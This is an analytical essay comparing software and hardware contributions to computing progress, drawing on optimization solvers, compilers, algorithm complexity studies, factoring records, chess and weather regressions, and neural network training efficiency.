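Neither number is a true average speedup. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of the models, and the direct comparison treats every failure as if the solver had finished in 30,000 seconds, so 68 is too low. The product can also be too high, because each of its steps covers a different set of models. Suppose model A takes 100 seconds in the first of three versions and 10 in the other two, while model B takes just over 30,000 seconds in the first two versions and 3,000 in the third. The first step counts only A, since neither version solves B within 30,000 seconds, and shows a gain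 of 10. The second step counts both models, with gains of 1 and 10, for a geometric mean of 3.2. The product is 32, although each model became only about ten times faster.

Whether software or hardware contributed more depends on which software speedup is used, 68-fold from the direct comparison or 29,000-fold from the product. If machines improved 1,600-fold over these sixteen years, as Bixby estimated for 1988 to 2004, software's share on a logarithmic scale is 36% with the direct comparison and 58% with the product.

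*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) warns that Bixby was running a solver company and had an incentive to show large gains, but considers his estimate conservative because of the time limit. This assessment overlooks the upward bias from the changing set of models. Other researchers have since repeated such multiplied figures as plain speedups. For example, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a machine-independent factor of 780,000 between 1991 and 2015.

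Bixby later multiplied his earlier total by the gains from six new versions of Gurobi and got a software speedup of 1.3 million times. In his slides, he says a current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a current machine. He appears to have calculated this figure by dividing 1.3 million by a hardware gain of about 4,300, rather than measuring it in an experiment.

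### Solvers from 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues ran three solvers from 2000 to 2003 and five from 2017 to 2020 on the same modern desktop computer, and kept the fastest time in each group for each model. The best solver varies from model to model, so this method measures what the whole field could do in each period.

To measure hardware progress, Koch and colleagues needed a program that had not changed. They used CPLEX's special method for network problems, which takes exactly the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. On sixteen problems, it averaged 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern computer, so the hardware had become about 20 times faster. When other work kept the modern computer's remaining cores busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, which reduces the hardware speedup to less than 10 times.

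| | Models that both groups solved | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Combined gain | Software's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 56 of 60 | 9× | 20× | 180× | 42% |
| Mixed-integer | 105 of 339 | 50× | 20× | 1,000× | 57% |

The combined gains assume the software and hardware speedups multiply. Koch and colleagues also timed nine mixed-integer models with old solvers on the Pentium III and new solvers on the modern machine. The speedups ranged from 33 to about 44,000, with a geometric mean of roughly 560, which is at least the same order of magnitude as 1,000. In the most extreme case, the number of nodes fell from 28,354 to one.

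The factor of 50 leaves out what Koch and colleagues consider the most impressive progress. Of the 240 models in a standard collection from 2017, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers averaged 104 seconds on those 149. As with the unsolved SAT instances, any speedup that includes these models depends on how the tester counts a failure. The usual method counts it as the full time limit, and some testers multiply that by 10 or 100 as a penalty. For the whole collection, the software gain then comes out as follows:

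| Time limit | No penalty | Tenfold penalty | Hundredfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37× | 226× | 1,374× |
| 24 hours | 335× | 1,647× | 8,125× |

With a 20× hardware speedup, software's share ranges from 55% to 75% on these figures. Koch and colleagues preferred to report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable models separately, which is more honest but doesn't give a single estimate of software's share.

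According to Koch and colleagues, a typical mixed-integer model starts out unsolvable and first becomes solvable almost always through better algorithms. Better algorithms and better hardware then both speed it up until it counts as easy, after which nearly all further gains come from hardware. Tests on recently solved models will therefore show a larger share of gains from software, and tests on old, easy models will show a larger share from hardware. Koch and colleagues left out models that were too quick to time and models that the new solvers couldn't solve in six hours. The second group includes several models from 2003 on which two decades of work had made little progress. Vendors also tune their solvers on these public collections, which makes new versions look better than they would on a customer's own models.

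The 50-fold gain also includes some improvement from hardware. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight cores, while the old ones ran integer models on one. The hardware factor of 20 comes from single-core tests, so any benefit from the extra cores counts as software. But programmers had to redesign the solvers to use those cores, which raises the same question of credit that Hyatt and Dailey disputed about chess.

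No current solver would run on the 32-bit Pentium III, so Koch and colleagues could measure the software gain only on a modern machine. If Christiano's argument about chess engines also applies to solvers, the gain would be smaller on 2001 machines, which lacked the memory and cores that today's solvers are designed to use.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make this problem worse. Koch and colleagues reported that no leading solver used GPUs as of 2020. GPUs work best on dense tables of numbers, but the tables in planning models consist mostly of zeros, which solvers skip to save time. Newer methods for linear programs mostly multiply the whole table by a list of numbers repeatedly, which suits a GPU much better. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits GPUs with continuing progress in linear programming. It puts the total speedup of mixed-integer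 solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, without separating software from hardware. A test on one machine could hardly separate the two for GPU methods, because the new methods lose much of their advantage on an ordinary processor and the old solvers can't use a GPU at all.

### Compilers

Optimization solvers are a popular example partly because they improved so much, so they may not be typical. Compilers improved far more slowly over the same decades. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half in jest, that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. According to *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001), he assumed that a compiler's optimizations make a program about four times faster, which is two doublings, and that researchers had needed 36 years to develop them.

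Scott tested the factor of four by running standard programs on one workstation with and without the compiler's optimizations. With the optimizations, programs that work mainly with whole numbers ran 3.3 times faster, and scientific programs ran 8.1 times faster. Spread over 45 years of compiler research, these gains are roughly 3% and 5% a year, compared with about 60% a year from hardware.

This test uses a modern compiler with its optimizations turned off as a stand-in for an old compiler. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, call this approach wrong because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Scott acknowledged that his compiler still did some useful work with its optimizations off, which would make compiler progress look smaller than it was. Lopes and Regehr nevertheless suspect that Proebsting's law overstates the gains.

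Comparing real versions gives even lower figures. A blog post also titled *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) tested two versions of the LLVM compiler, from 2010 and 2020, on a library of graphics code. The newer version took about twice as long to compile the code, which usually ran 10–20% faster, a gain of 1–2% a year. Proebsting's law predicts a gain of about 50% over ten years. The test took one evening, and the library's programmers had already tuned the code by hand, so the compiler had less left to improve. Other comparisons also found slow progress. *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) describes a program that ran faster when compiled with an eight-year-old compiler than with the latest versions of two major ones.

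### Rewriting one program for one chip

Programmers who rewrite their code for a particular chip can gain much more than a new compiler gives them. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, multiplied two large matrices, which are square tables of numbers, on an 18-core Intel computer. They started with a simple Python program and made it faster in stages. A slide by John Hennessy (2020) gives the rounded factors:

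| Change | Speedup | Hardware feature it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the Python program in C | 50× | None in particular |
| Running the loops in parallel | 7× | 18 cores |
| Working on blocks small enough to stay in the cache | 20× | The cache, a small, fast memory on the chip |
| Using vector instructions | 9× | Circuits that process several numbers at once |
| All four | 63,000× | |

Each of these programs multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. Because that number is the same for every version, an AI researcher would count the whole gain as higher utilization and none of it as algorithmic progress. A factor of 63 comes from using multiple cores and vector instructions, and programmers could not have obtained it on a chip without those features.

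*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) breaks the early stages down further, using a teaching version of the example. Reordering the loops so that the C program reads adjacent numbers in memory made it 6.5 times faster. Turning on the compiler's optimizations then made it another 3.3 times faster, the same factor as Scott's average for whole-number programs.

Starting from Python inflates the 63,000-fold total. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls the language completely unsuited to this problem and says to expect very exaggerated results from it. Measured from the first C program, the gain is about 1,300-fold. Neither figure is a rate of progress, because all the programs ran on the same computer at about the same time, and the slow ones were never the best available. Python programmers who need to multiply large matrices normally call a library that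 specialists have already tuned, so very few of them could get a 63,000-fold speedup.

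## Counting operations in algorithm theory

Computer scientists can use a method's description to work out how many operations it needs for an input of a given size, without running it. They can do this for a method from 1950 as well as for a recent one, whereas timing old programs against new ones works only where the old programs still run and covers one field at a time. A study based on operation counts can therefore cover much more of computing than a test on real machines.

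### Why gains grow with problem size

Computer scientists usually keep only the fastest-growing part of the operation count. If a simple way of sorting n names takes ½(n² + n) operations, they drop the ½ and the smaller term and call O(n²) the method's asymptotic complexity. Insertion sort is O(n²) and merge sort is O(n log n), where log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1.

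| Items to sort | n² | n log n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100× |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000× |

Merge sort's advantage is 500 times larger on the longer list, but a faster processor speeds up both jobs by about the same factor. Any comparison of algorithms with hardware therefore depends on problem size, much as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on training compute.

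### 113 families of algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson asked whether the linear programming speedups cited by the US President's advisers were typical. They identified eleven subfields from the courses of 20 leading universities and, for each subfield, picked one textbook per decade since the 1960s where one existed. They used these 57 textbooks to identify the problems the field considered important, and gathered the algorithms from 1,137 research papers. This produced 113 algorithm families, each a group of methods for solving the same problem, with an average of eight methods per family.

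For a problem of size n, they calculated

improvement = (operations of the old algorithm) / (operations of the new algorithm)

yearly improvement = improvement^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years, counted from 1940 at the earliest. One family solves the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The brute-force method of 1977 needed n³ operations, and by 1982 computer scientists had reduced this to n² , then n log n, then n. For a list of a million numbers, the total improvement is a trillionfold. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that is 93% a year, although all of it came in the first five.

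Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress by the growth in SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017. Their earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, put the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32% a year. Replacing an n² algorithm with an n log n one happens to give the same gain at a million items.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
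|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

So hardware improved faster than most families at all three sizes, and the median family overtakes it only at about a trillion items. But improvement varied widely between families. Just under half barely improved, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In that last group, the first algorithm typically took exponential time, meaning that each additional item multiplied the work, and a later one took only polynomial time, such as n² or n³. No plausible improvement in hardware could match that gain for a large problem. The draft's results for 128 families were nearly the same (17%, 30% and 45% beat hardware), so the findings don't depend much on the exact list of families.

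For the nearest-neighbor family, where the task is to find the stored item most similar to a given one, the gain from algorithmic progress depends heavily on the number of items. A single discovery, which reduced the number of operations from n to log n, made the task 15 times faster for 100 items and about 4 million times faster for 100 million.

The yearly rates also depend heavily on the reference algorithm, which is the first one in each family and often a brute-force method. For the maximum subarray problem, the n³ method was the best available for two years at most. The gain at a million items is a trillionfold when measured from that method, but only 20-fold when measured from the n log n method that replaced it.

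Many algorithm families stopped improving because they had reached the best possible complexity. A list of n names can be in n! different orders, and comparing two names at best halves the number of possibilities. Sorting a million names by comparisons therefore takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort needs about 20 million. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked for such limits in the same 113 families and found that 64% already had an algorithm of the best possible complexity, though some of the limits rest on unproved conjectures. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, put the share at around half. These limits help explain why a third of the known families improved in the 1970s and only 7% in the 2010s. Once a family reaches its limit, further speedups have to come from hardware,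 from code that uses the machine better, or from relaxing the problem.

### Dropped constants

Leaving out constants would overstate progress if newer algorithms tended to have larger ones. Only 11% of the papers gave full operation counts, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, using published outlines of the programs. Including the constants made almost no difference to the size of the improvements. They caution that the remaining families could be different, because operations are harder to count in complicated algorithms, which may also have larger constants.

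Matrix multiplication is the best-known exception. The ordinary method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) recounts how mathematicians have lowered it since. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177 with the help of an AI system (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, 2026). OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October.

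Going from n³ to n^2.25 would cut the number of operations 512-fold for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices that Leiserson and colleagues multiplied, if constant factors didn't matter. But OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* supplies an explicit algorithm, but the exponent describes only how the work grows with n, not how long a chip takes. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of even the 1990 method in this line. Rewriting the n³ method for one chip made it tens of thousands of times faster, but that counts as no progress in an asymptotic analysis.

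Constants matter most when the asymptotic gain is small. Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, is the standard method for finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. On networks with few links per point, it takes about n log n operations. An algorithm from 2025 takes about n (log n)^(2/3), a landmark in theory but a gain of only 2.7-fold for a million points, ignoring constants. In *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) calculated that if the new algorithm's constant is twice as large as Dijkstra's, it is faster on networks of more than 256 points. If the constant is five times as large, that threshold rises to about 10^38 points. In their tests on random networks, grids and US road maps, Dijkstra's algorithm was generally three to four times faster, and they estimated that the new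 one would overtake it only on networks of far more than 10^67 points.

This is less of a problem for Sherry and Thompson's totals than it may seem. They compare the first algorithm in a family with the last. Where a family improved a great deal, the gain is usually much too large for a constant factor of five or ten to cancel.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Sherry and Thompson count operations for the worst possible input, partly because most papers report this figure and partly because it requires no assumptions about which inputs are common. Real inputs can be much easier. For example, insertion sort needs only about n operations if the list is already in order, whereas merge sort needs n log n regardless of the order (Roughgarden, 2020, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*).

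Linear programming is the most famous case in which worst-case counts are a poor guide to practical speed. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems that force the simplex method, invented in the 1940s, to take exponential time, yet it routinely solves real problems with millions of variables. The later ellipsoid method takes polynomial time even in the worst case, so it would count among the transformative advances by Sherry and Thompson's measure. According to *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025), it had a negligible effect on practical linear programming because it typically ran about as slowly as its worst case. Worst-case counts also leave out the refinements that made CPLEX thousands of times faster, unless those refinements shorten the worst case too.

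Another rule leaves out progress on the hardest problems. When one exponential algorithm replaces another, Sherry and Thompson count the gain as zero, since neither could ever finish a problem with a thousand or more items. This is reasonable at those sizes, but their own example, an improvement from 2^(2n) to 2^n operations, would cut a problem with 20 items from about a trillion operations to a million. Every known method for SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, so the rule would exclude both the twenty years of progress that Fichte and colleagues measured and the gains in mixed-integer programming.

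Roughgarden considers worst-case analysis accurate for algorithms whose running time varies little among inputs of the same size, including many taught in undergraduate courses. Since Sherry and Thompson chose their algorithm families from textbooks, their sample probably contains more of these algorithms than a planning department or a chip designer would use.

Counts of operations also leave out the time a processor spends waiting for memory. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found no improvement in the working memory needed by nearly 80% of 118 algorithm families. The families that did improve outpaced the speed of access to main memory, which has risen by only about 3% a year since 2000. So for about a fifth of problems, algorithms may have done more than hardware to reduce memory delays, even though processors have improved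 much faster than most algorithms.

### Approximate answers

Sherry and Thompson included only algorithms that are guaranteed to find an exact answer, but many users would accept a slightly worse answer if it came sooner. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Finding the exact answer for one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm that takes about n³ operations for n stops can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

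Li and colleagues examined how often accepting an approximate answer makes a faster algorithm possible. They collected 332 approximation algorithms and compared the best of them with the best exact algorithms for 118 problems, essentially Sherry and Thompson's list with five additions. Approximation significantly improved the asymptotic running time for only about a fifth of the problems. When they calculated yearly rates of improvement for particular problem sizes, 85–90% of problems showed no noticeable speedup. Sixty of the 118 problems have no approximation algorithms, in some cases because the answer is yes or no and an approximate answer has no clear meaning.

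Where approximation helps, the gain can be large. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that take exponential time to solve exactly can be approximated in polynomial time. Algorithms that take time proportional to n or less, which are especially useful for very large datasets, exist for 43% of problems if approximation is allowed and 35% if it isn't. Accepting larger errors makes little difference. The main exception is the set cover problem, which involves choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. It becomes fast to solve only if the allowed error grows with the number of items, to roughly 14 times the optimum for a million items.

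These results make algorithmic progress look larger than in Sherry and Thompson's figures, mostly because some problems move from no effective progress to more than 1,000% a year. Most problems stay where they were. The study leaves out methods that work well in practice but whose error nobody has analyzed, so it probably understates what users gain by accepting inexact answers.

Li and colleagues also argue that if few classical problems have good approximations with guarantees, many of the functions that neural networks learn will probably lack guarantees too, since networks produce approximate answers. This is plausible for reliability, but it is little guide to typical performance. The simplex method also lacks a good worst-case guarantee, yet it is usually fast in practice. Roughgarden lists neural network training among the problems that theorists had dismissed as intractable but that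 simple methods often solve.

Operation counts cannot measure progress in AI directly, because they require a mathematical statement of the problem. For this reason, Sherry and Thompson excluded chess ratings, weather prediction, and tasks such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph. Nobody has defined a good answer to an ordinary question precisely enough to derive how many operations are needed to produce one, so AI researchers have to train models and measure how well they do.

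## Performance records over decades

Many fields have kept records of their best results for decades, such as chess ratings, errors in weather forecasts and the largest number anyone has factored. These records cover fields where nobody can rerun the old programs or count their operations. But new records usually came from both a newer program and a bigger computer, so researchers have to estimate what the computer contributed and attribute the rest to software.

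### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected performance records to estimate roughly how fast software might improve once AI systems could work on it. She concluded that gains from algorithmic progress were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which makes software's share a third to a half of the total.

| Domain | Main data | Progress | Software compared with hardware |
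|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 | 5–15% a year | Nearly all software, since the computers barely changed |
| Games | Chess and Go ratings | Chess: 50 rating points a year. Go: one handicap stone a year | About equal |
| Factoring | Record factorizations | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | A 2004 report on scientific computing | Exponential | About equal |
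| Operations research | CPLEX versions, staff scheduling | Integer programs: speed doubled every year | No general estimate |
| Machine learning | Speech, translation and vision tests | Shrinking gains in accuracy | No estimate |

The 50–100% range is a judgment rather than an average of the six domains. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, a SAT solver whose solving time falls 10% a year improves 30% as fast as hardware on a logarithmic scale. An integer programming solver that doubles in speed every year improves 200% as fast. The SAT figure is uncertain because Grace's detailed tables show solving times falling by 12–29% a year, more than her summary suggests.

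Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast, and trusted competitions more than examples chosen in hindsight. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50–100% figure "with low confidence".

### An estimate from factoring records

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. In December 2009, the largest number factored with a general method had 232 digits, according to LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*. Grace found that the computation used to set a record had increased about 10,000-fold since 1990. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* notes that this increase roughly matches the fall in computing prices, so better hardware could account for it without higher spending.

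Grace did not estimate software's contribution, because she had no good measure of how much harder the larger numbers were. Theory offers a rough one. For a number N, the work needed by the two main methods grows approximately as

quadratic sieve: exp( (ln N)^(1/2) · (ln ln N)^(1/2) )

number field sieve: exp( 1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

Subtracting twenty years of growth at 5.5 digits a year from 232 digits gives a starting point of 122 digits. The gain from software is then the growth in work divided by the growth in computation.

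| Reference algorithm | Growth in work, 122 to 232 digits | Growth in computation | Gain from software | Software gain relative to hardware (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic sieve | 75 million× | 10,000× | 7,500× | 97% |
| Number field sieve | 550,000× | 10,000× | 55× | 44% |

The quadratic sieve is the fairer baseline for 1990, when the number field sieve was still new. An estimate of software gains that uses the number field sieve as its baseline includes only later refinements to that method.

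The formulas leave out smaller terms, but the one for the number field sieve is roughly accurate. It implies that a 260-digit number takes 2.6 times as much work to factor as a 250-digit one. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor the 250-digit RSA-250, told Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that he expected roughly three times as much.

The growth in computation is just as uncertain. In 2000 the records switched from MIPS-years (the work of a computer that executes a million instructions a second for a year) to years on a 1 GHz processor. Grace counted one GHz-year as 1,000 MIPS-years because the figure was simple and about the right size, but a dip in her data suggests that the true figure was higher. If it was 3,000, computation grew 30,000-fold, and the two percentages fall to 76% and 28%. The same records therefore support estimates that hardware produced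 anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the gain.

Credit for recent records is even harder to divide between hardware and software. RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years on Intel processors, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). In September 2026 Stephen Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896 in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years. He had used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). By the formula, RSA-896 should have taken about 17,000 core-years on the older processors, so each GPU did the work of nearly 600 cores. The method was still the number field sieve, and *Is RSA broken?* calls the 2026 records "faster engineering, not a math break". As with the chess engines that programmers rewrote for new chips, the gain could be credited to either hardware or software.

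Grace's evidence on physics is thinner. It comes from a single report that argued for more support for large-scale simulation, which was an incentive to choose impressive examples. In one chart, software and hardware contributed about equally to progress in nuclear fusion simulations. For simulations of simple magnetic systems between 1970 and 1995, the report attributes three orders of magnitude of improvement to faster computers and seven to better algorithms.

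### Regressions on computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of both performance and computing power in five fields. They fitted a straight line in each:

performance = a + b · log₁₀(computing power) + error

Here b is the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. The fit also gives R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

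| Field | Observations | Improvement per tenfold increase in computing power | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 for each | Error lower by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

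Because the equation uses the logarithm of computing power, steady gains in performance require exponential growth in it. At these rates, gaining 1,000 chess points takes about 14,000 times as much computing power, and cutting the error of a three-day forecast by one degree takes about 1,000 times as much. This is partly because each extra move that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions, and doubling the resolution of a weather model takes about eight times the computation.

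Some of the data are very sparse. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing power figures for only five models. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too few or implausible.

The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. As with training compute, part of this growth came from higher spending rather than better hardware.

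### Two causes that rise together

The main weakness of these regressions is that software improved over the same years as computing power grew. Suppose that every five years, better software adds 100 points to a program's rating and ten times as much computing power adds another 100:

| Year | Computing power | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2005 | 10 | 1,200 |
| 2010 | 100 | 1,400 |
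| 2015 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

A regression of these data on computing power alone gives 200 points per tenfold increase and an R² of 100%, even though software produced half the gain.

To separate the causes, an analyst needs systems from the same date with different amounts of computing power. Suppose someone ran the 2015 program with a computing power of 10, and it was rated 1,400. That is 200 points above the 2005 system with the same power, so ten years of software progress added 200 points. It is also 200 points below the 2015 system with 100 times the power, so each tenfold increase in power added 100 points. The analyst must also include the date in the equation. Without it, a regression on all five systems gives 185 points per tenfold increase instead of 100, even though its R² is 85%.

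The top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs made one large jump around the end of 2008 and otherwise hardly rose for several years. The organizers had moved to faster computers with four times as many cores, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could tell that both the hardware and the new program contributed only because the average program on the list gained 120 points from the move, while other lists that kept their old hardware also showed a jump.

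Adding the date to a regression doesn't help much if computing power grows very steadily. Thompson and colleagues removed a time trend from BP's drilling record because companies drill the easiest wells first. They estimated that the success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year at constant computing power. BP's computing power grew 70% a year, which by their estimate added about 10 points a year. Large effects that nearly cancel are common when a regression can't distinguish two trends, so neither number is very reliable.

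Thompson and colleagues use engineering evidence to defend their claim that more computing power caused the gains. For example, the weather agency can test whether doubling its computing power would improve forecasts by letting a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two. They also argue that organizations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't improve results. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from it.

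They also repeated the analysis using changes from one observation to the next, which removes the shared long-term trend. The chess estimate fell from 242 points to 93, with an R² of only 3%, and the drilling estimate halved. The Go estimate stayed much closer to its original value, at 209 points. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear effect. This test may be too harsh, since programmers need time to make use of a new machine, but it suggests that the high R² values are due in large part to the shared trend.

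Experiments on single chess programs support the size of the original estimate. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 rating points from a tenfold increase in speed, and Stockfish 3 gained 189 from an eightfold one. But the estimate leaves little of the gain to software. Computing power in chess grew 38% a year, which gives 34 points a year at 242 points per tenfold increase. Ratings in the study rose by 37.6 points a year, so everything else contributed less than 4. Hyatt's tests of Crafty, however, found 24 points a year from software alone. If ratings rose by 50 points a year, as Grace estimated, everything else would have contributed 16.

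Thompson and colleagues, like Hyatt, measured a chess program's computing power by how many positions it examined per second, so they counted some of the programmers' work as computing power.

### Speedups and explained variance

Grace's 50–100% and Thompson and colleagues' 49–94% can both be right because they measure different things. Grace compared the performance gains from software with those from hardware, expressing them as speedups where the data allowed. Thompson and colleagues measured how closely performance followed computing power. In the invented example, software contributed as much as computing power, so Grace's figure would be 100%, and the R² for the four original systems is also 100%.

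Software progress lowers R² only when it speeds up or slows down relative to computing power. This may partly explain the low figure for Go, where a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, greatly improved programs in 2006. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they attribute half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". An R² of 88% for chess therefore doesn't mean that software contributed only 12%.

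### Methods that had to wait for bigger machines

Sometimes new software is useless until computers are powerful enough. Oil companies look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and calculating the rock's structure from the echoes. In the late 1970s, computers could not solve the full equations for complex models, so companies worked with two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modeling became possible by 1982, after computing power grew and became cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70% for wells drilled with three-dimensional methods and 30–35% for wells drilled without them.

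Suppose the whole gain of 35 to 40 percentage points needed both the new method and the bigger computer. The whole gain would then be an interaction term, which the Shapley decomposition would split equally by convention. The method would have no fixed share, because it would add nothing on a small computer and the full 35 to 40 points on a large one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, where some improvements brought benefits only as training compute increased.

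A method can also be known for decades before hardware makes it competitive. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, when everyone else was at about 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the type of neural network they used, called it "my good old convolutional net" in an email quoted by Grace. He credited the team's success to a very efficient GPU program, which let them train a model in about a week on one machine and try many variations.

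## Training AI models to a fixed score

AI researchers can avoid the uncertainty of long-run performance records by choosing a score and finding the least training compute each year's methods need to reach it. They count operations rather than seconds, so faster chips don't affect the result. Old AI models are also easier to get running again than old SAT solvers, because researchers can retrain them on current machines from public code.

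### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of this kind. Their baseline was AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team won the 2012 image recognition contest. Each model labels photographs from the ImageNet collection, and an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet, which got 79.1% right, and then worked out how much compute fifteen later models needed to reach that score.

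Training compute here is the product of the operations per image, the number of images (1.28 million) and the number of passes through them. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 44 times less compute. These models each held the record for a time:

| Model | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Reduction in compute |
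|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown compared this with Moore's law, which gives an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 61% of the combined gain. Epoch AI later estimated that computation per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. By that measure, hardware gained only 7-fold and software's share is 66%.

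Software's share is much smaller when compared with total compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mostly because developers spent more and used more chips in parallel. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold software gain up to 2018 and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software accounted for 20% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. They call the estimate speculative. It applies a gain measured on image recognition to far larger runs, many of which trained systems for games and language.

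### How firm is the factor of 44?

The factor depends on details of the training. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model. With the standard schedule, many models reached the target on exactly the 31st pass, just after the rate dropped tenfold. A smoother schedule often cut the compute needed to reach the target by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. At one doubling every 16 months, that reduction equals 16 to 32 months of progress.

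A fixed target can also miss real improvements. VGG-11, a 2014 network, was more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it counts as no progress by this measure. Hernandez and Brown therefore tried a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. Efficiency at that level doubled every 17 months, so the choice of target seems to have mattered little in image recognition. The choice of task mattered more, since they estimated from published figures that efficiency in translation doubled every six months, with the Transformer needing 61 times less compute than a leading system from three years earlier.

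Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold figure understates progress in image recognition, mainly because it leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. They suggest that advances of this kind might cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more. For example, they guess that scaling up DQN, an early program that learned Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. Nobody has carried out these training runs, although researchers could estimate the compute for some of them from scaling laws.

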